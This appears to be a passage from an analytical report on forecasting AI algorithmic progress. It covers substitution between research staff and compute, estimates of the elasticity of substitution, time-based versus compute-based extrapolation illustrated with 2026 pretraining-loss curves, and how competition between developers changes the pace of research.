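Among the others, the compute behind each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on each innovation. New ideas may need larger tests than old ones did, or researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it. Barnett's data are not enough to tell which.

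Barnett then found that a legal limit restricting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the growth continues, however, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, so limits near those levels could have some effect by then.

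The transformer fits Josephson's argument poorly. It is the largest single efficiency gain on record, and its inventors tested it on one machine with eight chips, using less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 2025 frontier training run. But they tested it mainly on translation, and Barnett's figures exclude the later work that showed its value at larger scales.

The figures also leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI, and all work on reinforcement learning, which could make research appear to need less compute than it does. On the other hand, researchers facing a compute limit would use it more carefully, so they might get the same results with less. Barnett also counts every innovation equally. If a few account for most of the gain in efficiency, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a limit that blocked half the innovations could block far more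 or far less than half the progress.

### Combining staff and compute

To calculate I, a forecaster has to say how far extra staff can make up for a lack of compute. The simplest assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, named after two American researchers of the 1920s:

I = E^γ·L^(1−γ)

The weight γ is the percentage by which research input I rises when compute rises by one percent. If γ is two-thirds, ten times the compute raises I about 4.6-fold, and ten times the staff raises it about 2.2-fold. Adding staff always raises I, with no upper limit, but the effect is weak. If compute stays fixed, the returns to adding staff are (1−γ)·r, or a third of r in this example.

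Whitfill and colleagues used this form to check their decision to leave staff out. With compute as the only research input, halving compute growth halved the growth of AI systems' time horizon. When they added staff and let staff keep growing at the same rate as before, time horizon growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving staff out therefore causes only a small error when forecasting the effect of a compute slowdown, but the error would not be small if AI greatly expanded research labour.

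Cobb-Douglas fixes in advance how easily one input replaces the other. The constant-elasticity form, usually known as CES, leaves that open:

I = [γ·E^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists usually describe this formula by its elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). This is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory would raise its ratio of compute to staff if staff became one percent more expensive relative to compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and increasing either one alone could raise research input without limit. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. In that case, if compute is fixed, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as staff grows, and research input I can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) times E.

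The next table shows how research input rises from a starting value of 1 when labour grows and compute does not. All but the last column give compute and labour equal weight.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, if compute has a weight of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
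| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

For a tenfold increase in labour, σ hardly matters unless it is very low, so a forecaster who expects laboratories to keep hiring as they have can use Cobb-Douglas without much risk. The dispute over σ is about what would happen if AI multiplied research labour by a thousand or more.

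### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the way leading laboratories divide their budgets. Computation has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that can easily replace staff with compute should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have kept much the same mix. If w is the wage and p the price of compute, a laboratory that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose

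ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations on DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The slope was 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then considered that useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. If so, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which they measured as research compute divided by the training compute of its models. Using this measure in place of compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

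The results conflict because the two measures of compute's price moved in opposite directions. In both cases, wages fell as a share of spending. A single operation became cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure laboratories appear to have switched to the cheaper input. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than prices fell, so by that measure laboratories appear to have paid more for experiments that staff could not replace.

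Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The data are better for the compute version. But if that version described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the slope, and the slope changed completely. This is a reason to take the experiments version seriously, though both could be wrong.

Their weakest data are on research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also seems inconsistent with Denain and Wu's finding that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs. A constant error in the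 ratio would not affect the slope, since only relative changes matter, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant.

Most of their checks gave similar answers. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they estimated σ at 2.30 for the compute version and −0.01 for the experiments version. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate for the compute version fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that compute sets a ceiling. The study is mainly useful for showing that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier models. It gives little reason to prefer any particular value of σ.

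### Whether compute limits bind early or late

Before this study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and suggested that complementarity this strong would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he described as a rough research note.

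Davidson's main example gives research labour and compute equal weights and sets ρ to −0.2. With unlimited AI labour and today's compute, software would improve about thirty times as fast as now. The manufacturing estimate of ρ, about −0.4, would limit the speedup to about sixfold. Davidson considers a maximum speedup below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hold back progress only after research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

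He gives several reasons to expect weaker limits in AI research than in a factory:

- Economists have mostly studied cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, which says little about a millionfold change.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to Cobb-Douglas, perhaps because firms reorganise to make use of whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks.
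- Factory data capture more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments is not really fixed.
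- AI might improve by several routes, including better use of small experiments and better software around existing models. Compute blocks progress only if it blocks all of them.

The central argument is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute, but it fails if only near-frontier experiments are informative. Better algorithms make the frontier model and the experiment equally more efficient, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson again replies that progress has not slowed as frontier-scale experiments became scarcer. This is good evidence that the number of these experiments does not strictly limit progress. It is weaker evidence against a looser limit, because an individual laboratory could have kept up its own number of experiments by spending more, and the number of researchers was rising at the same time.

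The thirtyfold figure also depends heavily on the assumption that compute and labour start with equal weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight, the same ρ gives a ceiling of 7.6, below the level that Davidson finds implausible, and ρ must be about −0.12 to keep the ceiling at thirty. Davidson also assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research input. If duplicated effort makes λ 0.5, a thirtyfold rise in input increases the pace less than sixfold.

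The limits also take effect somewhat earlier than Davidson suggests. He writes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour raises the pace tenfold at −0.2 and 32-fold at 0, which is already a large gap for forecasting a date. He considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible because of what AI researchers told him they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. The researchers may be right, but no one has tested their claims.

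Some evidence against a low σ comes from the growth of compute, which has far outpaced the growth of staff since 2012. If the two were strong complements, laboratories should by now have more chips than their researchers could use, yet they still compete for both. This is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but much weaker evidence if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less than the number of operations. For large increases in labour, a forecaster should run the calculation with ρ at 0, −0.2 and −0.4, and with compute's weight at one-half and two-thirds. The results will vary widely, and the evidence does not justify a narrower range.

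Experiments could narrow this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### What a forecaster must collect

The calculation is simpler for ordinary growth in inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that if laboratories spend their budgets efficiently, the growth rate of I is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of research spending. This is because an efficient laboratory moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful. A 1% increase in an input that takes two-thirds of the budget then raises I by twice as much as a 1% increase in one that takes a third.

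| Quantity | Available evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research staff | OpenAI's total staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022 (Ho and Whitfill) | Headcounts include sales and operations staff |
| Growth of research compute | OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year over the same period (Ho and Whitfill) | Total spending includes the cost of serving users |
| Compute's share of research spending | 59% to 75%, by an informed guess (Ho and Whitfill) | Companies rarely publish the breakdown |
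| Compute for AI systems that help with research | No figures for its share of spending (Cunningham and colleagues) | It may be growing very quickly |

Research compute should be estimated separately from total compute because its share of the total can change. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. For 2026, the company committed to about $50 billion of total compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These figures suggest that research took a little over half of the total in 2025. If its share fell to 40% in 2026, spending on research compute would rise 2.2-fold while total spending roughly tripled. The forecast must also account for falling prices, since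 each dollar buys more computation than it did the year before.

The compute used to run AI assistants is the input most likely to make the projection wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. An average based on past staff and experiments would leave out most of that change.

Research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, using the figures for OpenAI and a weight of two-thirds on compute. Assuming r is 1, efficiency grew at the same rate. If growth now slows to 1.5-fold a year for staff and twofold for research compute, research input will grow 1.8-fold a year. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 310-fold at the old rate, or 20-fold if it switched to the new rate at once. The research equation gives 58-fold if λ and β are both 0.5, and 37-fold if they are both 1. Both results exceed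 20-fold because efficiency growth takes years to fall to its new rate.

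## Deciding between time and compute

Time-based and compute-based extrapolation fit the historical record almost equally well, so the record helps little in choosing between them. The evidence that does help comes from unusual cases, and it depends on which kind of compute the forecaster means.

### Why past data fit both formulas

A single equation contains both:

ln A = a + g·t + η·ln C

Let g be the growth in efficiency that comes with time alone, and η the exponent from the compute-based formula. If compute grows at a steady rate k, efficiency grows at the rate g + ηk. An analyst can measure that sum but can't tell how much each part contributes. With an eight-month halving time, efficiency grows 2.83-fold a year, so the sum is ln 2.83 = 1.04. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, k is ln 4.1 = 1.41. A purely time-based account (g = 1.04, η = 0) then fits as well as a purely compute-based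 one (g = 0, η = 0.74) or an even split (g = 0.52, η = 0.37).

In practice compute deviates from its trend, and only those deviations provide information about η. Suppose there are ten yearly observations, compute typically differs from its trend by a factor of 1.5, and each estimate of efficiency is typically wrong by a factor of 2. The standard error of η is then about ln 2/(ln 1.5 × √10), or 0.54. A 95% interval would extend about 1.1 either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish 0 from 0.74.

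Errors in compute estimates make η look too small. Analysts usually infer efficiency from a model's performance and its estimated training compute, so if they overestimate the compute threefold, the algorithms look three times less efficient than they are. The errors therefore make high compute and low efficiency appear together. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

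Cases in which time and compute did not rise together are more informative:

- **Fields where hardware and algorithms moved apart.** If hardware drives algorithms, algorithms should not stand still for decades while hardware improves.
- **Periods when compute growth changed.** Efficiency growth should change too under the compute-based formula, but not under the time-based one.
- **Developers with little compute.** They should have worse algorithms if efficiency depends on a developer's own compute.

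### Older fields of computing

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in fields including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. In chess and Go, each seemed to account for about half of the improvement, though the chess estimates were noisy.

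The economist Robin Hanson saw no obvious reason for hardware and algorithms to improve at similar rates, since huge, closely coordinated companies make hardware, while many small teams that copy one another make algorithms. His preferred explanation was that better hardware leads to better algorithms, because researchers always have plenty of ideas and faster computers let them test more. He later added another possibility, that researchers already know of better algorithms but can't use them until computers are large enough to handle their overhead.

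Grace also quoted other people's estimates for particular problems. If hardware alone had driven the algorithmic gains in these cases, the exponent η would be the logarithm of the algorithmic gain divided by the logarithm of the hardware gain.

| Problem | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000-fold | 43,000-fold | 1.5 |
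| Sparse systems of linear equations | 25 years | 10⁴-fold | 10⁶-fold | 1.5 |
| Simulating many interacting bodies | 30 years | 10⁷-fold | 10¹⁰-fold | 1.4 |

These exponents are close together, which seems to favour Hanson. But people tend to quote such examples because the progress was impressive, and they rarely study problems where algorithms stopped improving.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson reduced this selection effect in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by surveying 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously. Every family had access to the same improving hardware, so better hardware alone can't be enough to improve algorithms. Fields differ in how much room for improvement they have, and some soon reach the best possible method.

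Their results are compatible with Hanson's second explanation, because the gain depended on the size of the problem. For problems with a million inputs, 30% of the families had improved faster than hardware, compared with 43% for problems with a billion inputs. Larger computers make larger problems practical, so users gain more even from algorithms published years earlier. However, Sherry and Thompson calculated how the number of steps grows with problem size rather than timing real programs. Many of the algorithms they studied also came from mathematical reasoning, which faster computers do little to help, so the survey is a weak guide to a field as experimental as deep learning.

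A common cause could also produce the similarity. When a field becomes valuable, companies buy more computers for it and hire more researchers, so hardware and algorithms improve together without one driving the other. Hanson's theory makes a prediction that could help distinguish these explanations. Individual processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, while the number working in parallel kept growing. If his theory is right, parallel algorithms should have kept improving after that, while improvement in strictly sequential ones should have slowed.

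The switch from LSTMs to transformers fits this, because an LSTM processes text one token at a time, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. But it mainly shows that researchers choose designs to suit the available chips. Hardware could determine which algorithms succeed without determining how quickly efficiency improves.

### When compute growth changed

The early years of deep learning provide a rough test. By Hernandez and Brown's figures, the compute of the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about eightfold a year, while efficiency in image classification rose 25-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. That implies an η of about 0.26. Compute growth later slowed to four- or fivefold a year, so the compute-based formula predicts that efficiency growth would have slowed too. But Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, 2.8-fold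 a year, is faster than the earlier rate for images. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because the two rates come from different tasks.

OpenAI's recent history is a closer test because it concerns one company. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured all the models on the same private sample of its own code. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, so it gave the correct token a typical probability of 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

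The loss hardly changed for almost three years and then fell steeply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, online commenter gw (2026) attributes the steep fall to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixing its problems and applying the accumulated research while also making its training runs larger. If so, the fall is partly a delayed effect of earlier discoveries. At 2.83-fold a year, two years of research would produce an eightfold gain in efficiency. If the whole gain reached users in one model, a chart of release dates would show a sudden jump even though the discoveries had come at a steady rate.

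This account fits a mixture of the two formulas, in which research continues over time but a company needs a large new training run to use all the results, but it doesn't show that compute growth produced the discoveries. It suggests that a change in the release trend over a few months is weak evidence about the underlying rate of research.

The shape of the curve may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not allow for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape might be a product of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

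### What Anthropic's curve adds

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent figures for Claude in a December 2026 post. The table takes its numbers from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not comparable. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch AI index.

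| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's rate of improvement thus roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold over a similar period. If progress in pretraining depended only on time, the two companies' rates should have risen by similar factors.

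Capability scores show a similar difference between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the trend became about twice as steep for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the industry-wide trend would depend on when companies adopted a technique and how much they spent on it, and would continue only as long as someone kept finding new techniques of similar value.

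Neither curve shows how fast efficiency grows. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, but companies usually keep those figures secret. Without them, we can't tell whether a falling loss came from better algorithms or larger runs. Loss could also stay flat despite progress if a company used better algorithms to make its models cheaper instead of stronger.

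Even converting the fall in loss into effective compute requires guessing the lower limit of the loss, L₀. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the November 2026 model, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.225. If we use, for illustration, the transformer exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, this fall is equivalent to about ten times as much compute if L₀ is zero, and about 340 times as much if L₀ is 0.15.

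The table also shows that loss can miss large differences in capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses but very different capabilities, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning.

### Kaplan's statement about training compute

Kaplan's remarks on compute are more useful for this question than the curves. Algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training.

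A rough calculation shows why this counts against dependence on training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A frontier model trained three years later with 10²⁶ FLOP used only five times as much. With η at 0.74, the compute-based formula predicts a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, while the time-based formula predicts about 23-fold. A 3.3-fold gain would mean that effective compute had risen only about 16-fold since GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with how much more the 2026 models can do.

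Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" allows exceptions such as Mythos and Fable, and guesses that Fable 5 may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be 15 times GPT-4's compute, for which the compute-based formula would predict a 7.4-fold gain in efficiency, still well below the time-based figure.

In an earlier example, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Capability can evidently rise for a while even when the largest training runs stop growing.

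None of this shows that progress would continue without growth in research compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Suppose a company has 10²⁷ FLOP one year and 4 × 10²⁷ the next, and uses 5 × 10²⁵ for its final training run in both years. Its research compute grows about fourfold while its training compute stays the same. If efficiency grows with research compute to the power of 0.74, it will eventually rise about 2.8-fold.

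*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that something like this has happened. In its model, the pace of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would raise the pace by 37%.

The distinction also affects the 2021 rule, which uses all the compute available to an HLMI project as its proxy for hardware, not the size of one training run. Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't refute the rule's compute-based option, but it does show that forecasters should not substitute the largest training run for the project's total compute once the two stop growing together.

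Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. backslashN observes that this would weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large training runs. It is also a reason to doubt that a cap on run size would slow algorithmic progress much. That doubt doesn't apply to a limit on total compute, which would also restrict experiments.

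### Developers with little compute

If algorithmic efficiency grew as a developer's own compute to the power of 0.74, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would have algorithms about 5.5 times less efficient. DeepSeek's V3 model is a counterexample, because it matched Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model with about a tenth of the chip-hours.

Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek read the same papers as everyone else, can hire people who have worked at other companies and can distil stronger models. A company that borrows ideas benefits from the research compute that other companies used to test them. The DeepSeek case is therefore strong evidence against a formula based on each developer's own compute, but weak evidence against one based on the compute of the whole field.

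Original discoveries are a better test than borrowed ones. DeepSeek itself devised some of V3's techniques, including a form of attention that needs much less memory. This shows that a developer with far fewer chips than the American leaders can make useful discoveries, although nobody knows how many more DeepSeek would have made with more chips. DeepSeek was still large enough to use the kind of innovations Davidson discusses, which work well only at scale, so its example is weak evidence about much smaller developers.

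Followers' success with little compute can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed everywhere at once, because there would be no better-supplied developers to borrow from.

### A worked comparison

Suppose efficiency has been growing 2.83-fold a year and compute 4.1-fold, and compute growth now falls to 1.5-fold a year. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the exponent that fits the past, η = ln 2.83/ln 4.1, which is about 0.74.
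2. For the time-based forecast, keep the old rate. Five years give 2.83⁵, or about 180-fold.
3. For the compute-based forecast, raise the new growth in compute to the power of η. Compute grows 1.5⁵, or 7.6-fold, and 7.6^0.74 is about 4.5.

The two answers differ by a factor of 40. A mixed model gives the results in between:

A(t) = A₀·exp((1 − w)·gt)·(C/C₀)^(wη)

The weight w is the share of past efficiency growth that depended on growth in compute. Here g is 1.04 and η is 0.74. Either value alone would account for the whole past rate, so the model matches the historical trend for any w.

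| Weight on compute (w) | Efficiency gain after 5 years | Rise in effective compute after 5 years | Years to a millionfold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (time-based) | 181-fold | 1,370-fold | 9.6 |
| 0.25 | 72-fold | 540-fold | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 28-fold | 220-fold | 12.9 |
| 0.75 | 11-fold | 85-fold | 15.5 |
| 1 (compute-based) | 4.5-fold | 34-fold | 19.6 |

If compute had continued to grow 4.1-fold a year, a millionfold rise would have taken 5.6 years at every weight.

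By Forethought's estimates, about half of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale, depended on larger training runs, which gives a starting value for w of about 0.5. Kaplan's statement suggests a lower weight for recent progress. Both are imprecise, so it would be reasonable to try weights from 0.25 to 0.75.

A mixed model assumes that time and compute both contribute. A forecaster who instead believes that one of the pure formulas is right, but doesn't know which, should run the whole forecast under each formula and combine the resulting dates, weighted by each formula's probability. With equal chances, half of the simulations would give a gain of about 181-fold and half about 4.5-fold. Using the 28-fold gain as a compromise would be wrong in this case, because neither formula predicts anything close to it.

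### When to use each method

Extrapolating over time is usually better for the next year or two, because labs have research results they have not yet used and experiments under way that will produce more. It is also simpler whenever compute is likely to keep growing at about its past rate, since the two methods then agree.

Over longer periods, the forecast depends on why compute growth is slowing. If a law or an engineering problem limits individual training runs but companies can still buy chips for experiments, the relevant input is the growth of research compute. Suppose research compute and training compute had both been growing 4.1-fold a year, and research compute now grows threefold while training compute grows 1.5-fold. With the same exponent of 0.74, efficiency would rise about 57-fold in five years, compared with 4.5-fold if the forecast used training compute.

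A shortage of chips or electricity would limit experiments as well as final runs, which justifies setting the weight on compute in the upper part of the range. But companies could still hire researchers, so a weight of 1 would probably be too pessimistic.

A loss of funding would be worse because it would reduce both staff and experiments. If funding has driven progress in both compute and algorithms, extrapolating from compute could then give roughly the right answer even if compute itself has little effect on algorithms, because compute would reflect how much the industry invests. The method would fail if investors cut spending on chips but not on researchers, or if chips became much cheaper while research budgets stayed the same.

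## Adjusting for a race between developers

The 2021 rule raises the estimate of algorithmic progress if developers are racing to HLMI. A race brings more money into research, but it also leads developers to hide results and repeat each other's work, so the net effect is uncertain. The right adjustment also depends on the period the forecaster's data cover. The leading companies have been racing since about 2023, so recent trends already include much of the effect.

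### How a race changes the pace

A race speeds up algorithmic progress mainly through funding, because investors and governments that fear coming second pay for more researchers and experiments than they otherwise would. But rivalry can't explain all of OpenAI's rapid growth in staff and compute since late 2022, because a company with such a popular product would have expanded even without competitors.

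One developer's success also pushes the others to move faster. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy contains a tension, because the leading company has the most influence on how carefully its rivals behave, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that "competition drives progress". Neither company quantifies the effect.

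Shorter release cycles give a one-time gain in the efficiency of public models, but they don't change the growth rate unless newer models also speed up the research. If a company releases a model every three months instead of every six, its latest public model is on average six weeks more recent. At a halving time of eight months, that is a gain of about 14%.

A race can also slow algorithmic progress. Companies that don't share results repeat each other's failed experiments. Staff who leave for a rival interrupt their projects, although they also take knowledge with them. Competition for customers can move researchers and chips from research to products.

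Of these, secrecy could slow progress the most. Suppose five equal laboratories share every result at once. If they stopped sharing entirely, each could draw on only a fifth as much research. With λ (how strongly extra research input speeds up progress) at 0.5, progress would at first be 45% as fast. Even if the race also doubled every laboratory's inputs, progress would be only 63% as fast as with open sharing.

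### Secrecy and copying since 2023

Leading companies now protect even fairly general information about their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

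Pretraining loss is sensitive too, though a loss curve doesn't show how to build a model. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI gave some thought to publishing its figures, because they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

Secrecy has not produced large leads, however. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that China is usually within six to twelve months of them. For example, OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a strong competitor, R1, in January 2025 and published its training method.

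Such short gaps have two possible explanations. Ideas may leak quickly through papers, job changes and distillation, in which case secrecy does little to slow the field. Or the companies may be making the same discoveries separately, in which case they are duplicating a great deal of work. Short gaps fit both explanations, so they are poor evidence about how much secrecy slows the field.

### Budgets in the 2021 model

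The 2021 model starts from the cost of the most expensive AI project to date. The budget may follow its recent steep trend for some years, and then normally grows with world GDP. A race changes this in one of two ways:

- **Companies race.** The budget rises to about the same share of world GDP as a technology firm's research and development budget.
- **A government runs a large project.** The budget rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP. The team thought this particularly likely if major governments were racing, and based the figure on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

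The industry has already come close to the first budget. Amazon, one of the biggest spenders on research and development, spent about $43 billion on it in 2020, or 0.05% of world GDP. The same share today would be about $60 billion. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, though that includes the cost of serving users.

One percent of American GDP would be roughly $300 billion, six times OpenAI's commitment of $50 billion. That budget may be too generous, since the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at only about 0.4% of GDP, which would now be about $125 billion. But even $300 billion is not far beyond the present trend, since a company that kept tripling its spending each year would get there from $50 billion in about 20 months.

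A state project might also absorb existing laboratories instead of adding to them. If it merged five companies that each spent $50 billion into one project spending $300 billion, the leading project's budget would rise sixfold but total spending would rise only by a fifth. For a sixfold rise, the compute-based formula, with the exponent of 0.74 used earlier, would predict a 3.8-fold gain in efficiency. But the companies could already have run most of the experiments behind that gain. The merged staff would benefit from sharing their results, but the formula doesn't measure that.

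A sudden sixfold increase in spending also produces less than a sixfold increase in research. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarce in the short run, so part of the extra money goes to higher pay and prices. Forecasters should therefore estimate the increase in staff and experiments as well as the increase in spending.

### Sizing the adjustment

When a race doubles research inputs, the growth rate of efficiency jumps by a factor of 2^λ and then gradually falls back, as it does after any one-off increase. If inputs stay at twice their planned level and were growing at the rate g_I, the research equation gives the growth rate after t years, relative to what it would have been without the race:

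2^λ / [2^λ − (2^λ − 1)·e^(−λ·g_I·t)]

This starts at 2^λ and falls towards 1. The table assumes that, without the race, inputs and efficiency would both have doubled every year. The returns to research, r, are therefore 1, and efficiency would have risen 32-fold over five years.

| λ | Immediate rise in growth rate | Time until half the extra growth has gone | Efficiency gain after 5 years | Gain if the forecaster wrongly keeps the higher rate for all 5 years |
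|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23-fold | 2.9 years | 51-fold | 71-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.41-fold | 1.5 years | 58-fold | 134-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.74-fold | 10 months | 62-fold | 418-fold |

The correct gains differ little across values of λ, so the choice of λ matters much less than accounting for how the effect fades. Ignoring the fade causes the largest error when λ is high, because the initial jump is then largest and disappears fastest.

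If r is 1, doubling inputs brings algorithmic progress forward by at most the time inputs would otherwise have taken to double, which is one year in this example. If inputs were already growing 3.2-fold a year, as the earlier estimate for OpenAI suggests, the limit is about seven months.

A race has a lasting effect on the growth rate only if it makes inputs grow faster year after year. This faster growth could continue only until budgets reached some limit, such as the 1% of GDP in the 2021 model.

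### Evidence on parallel research

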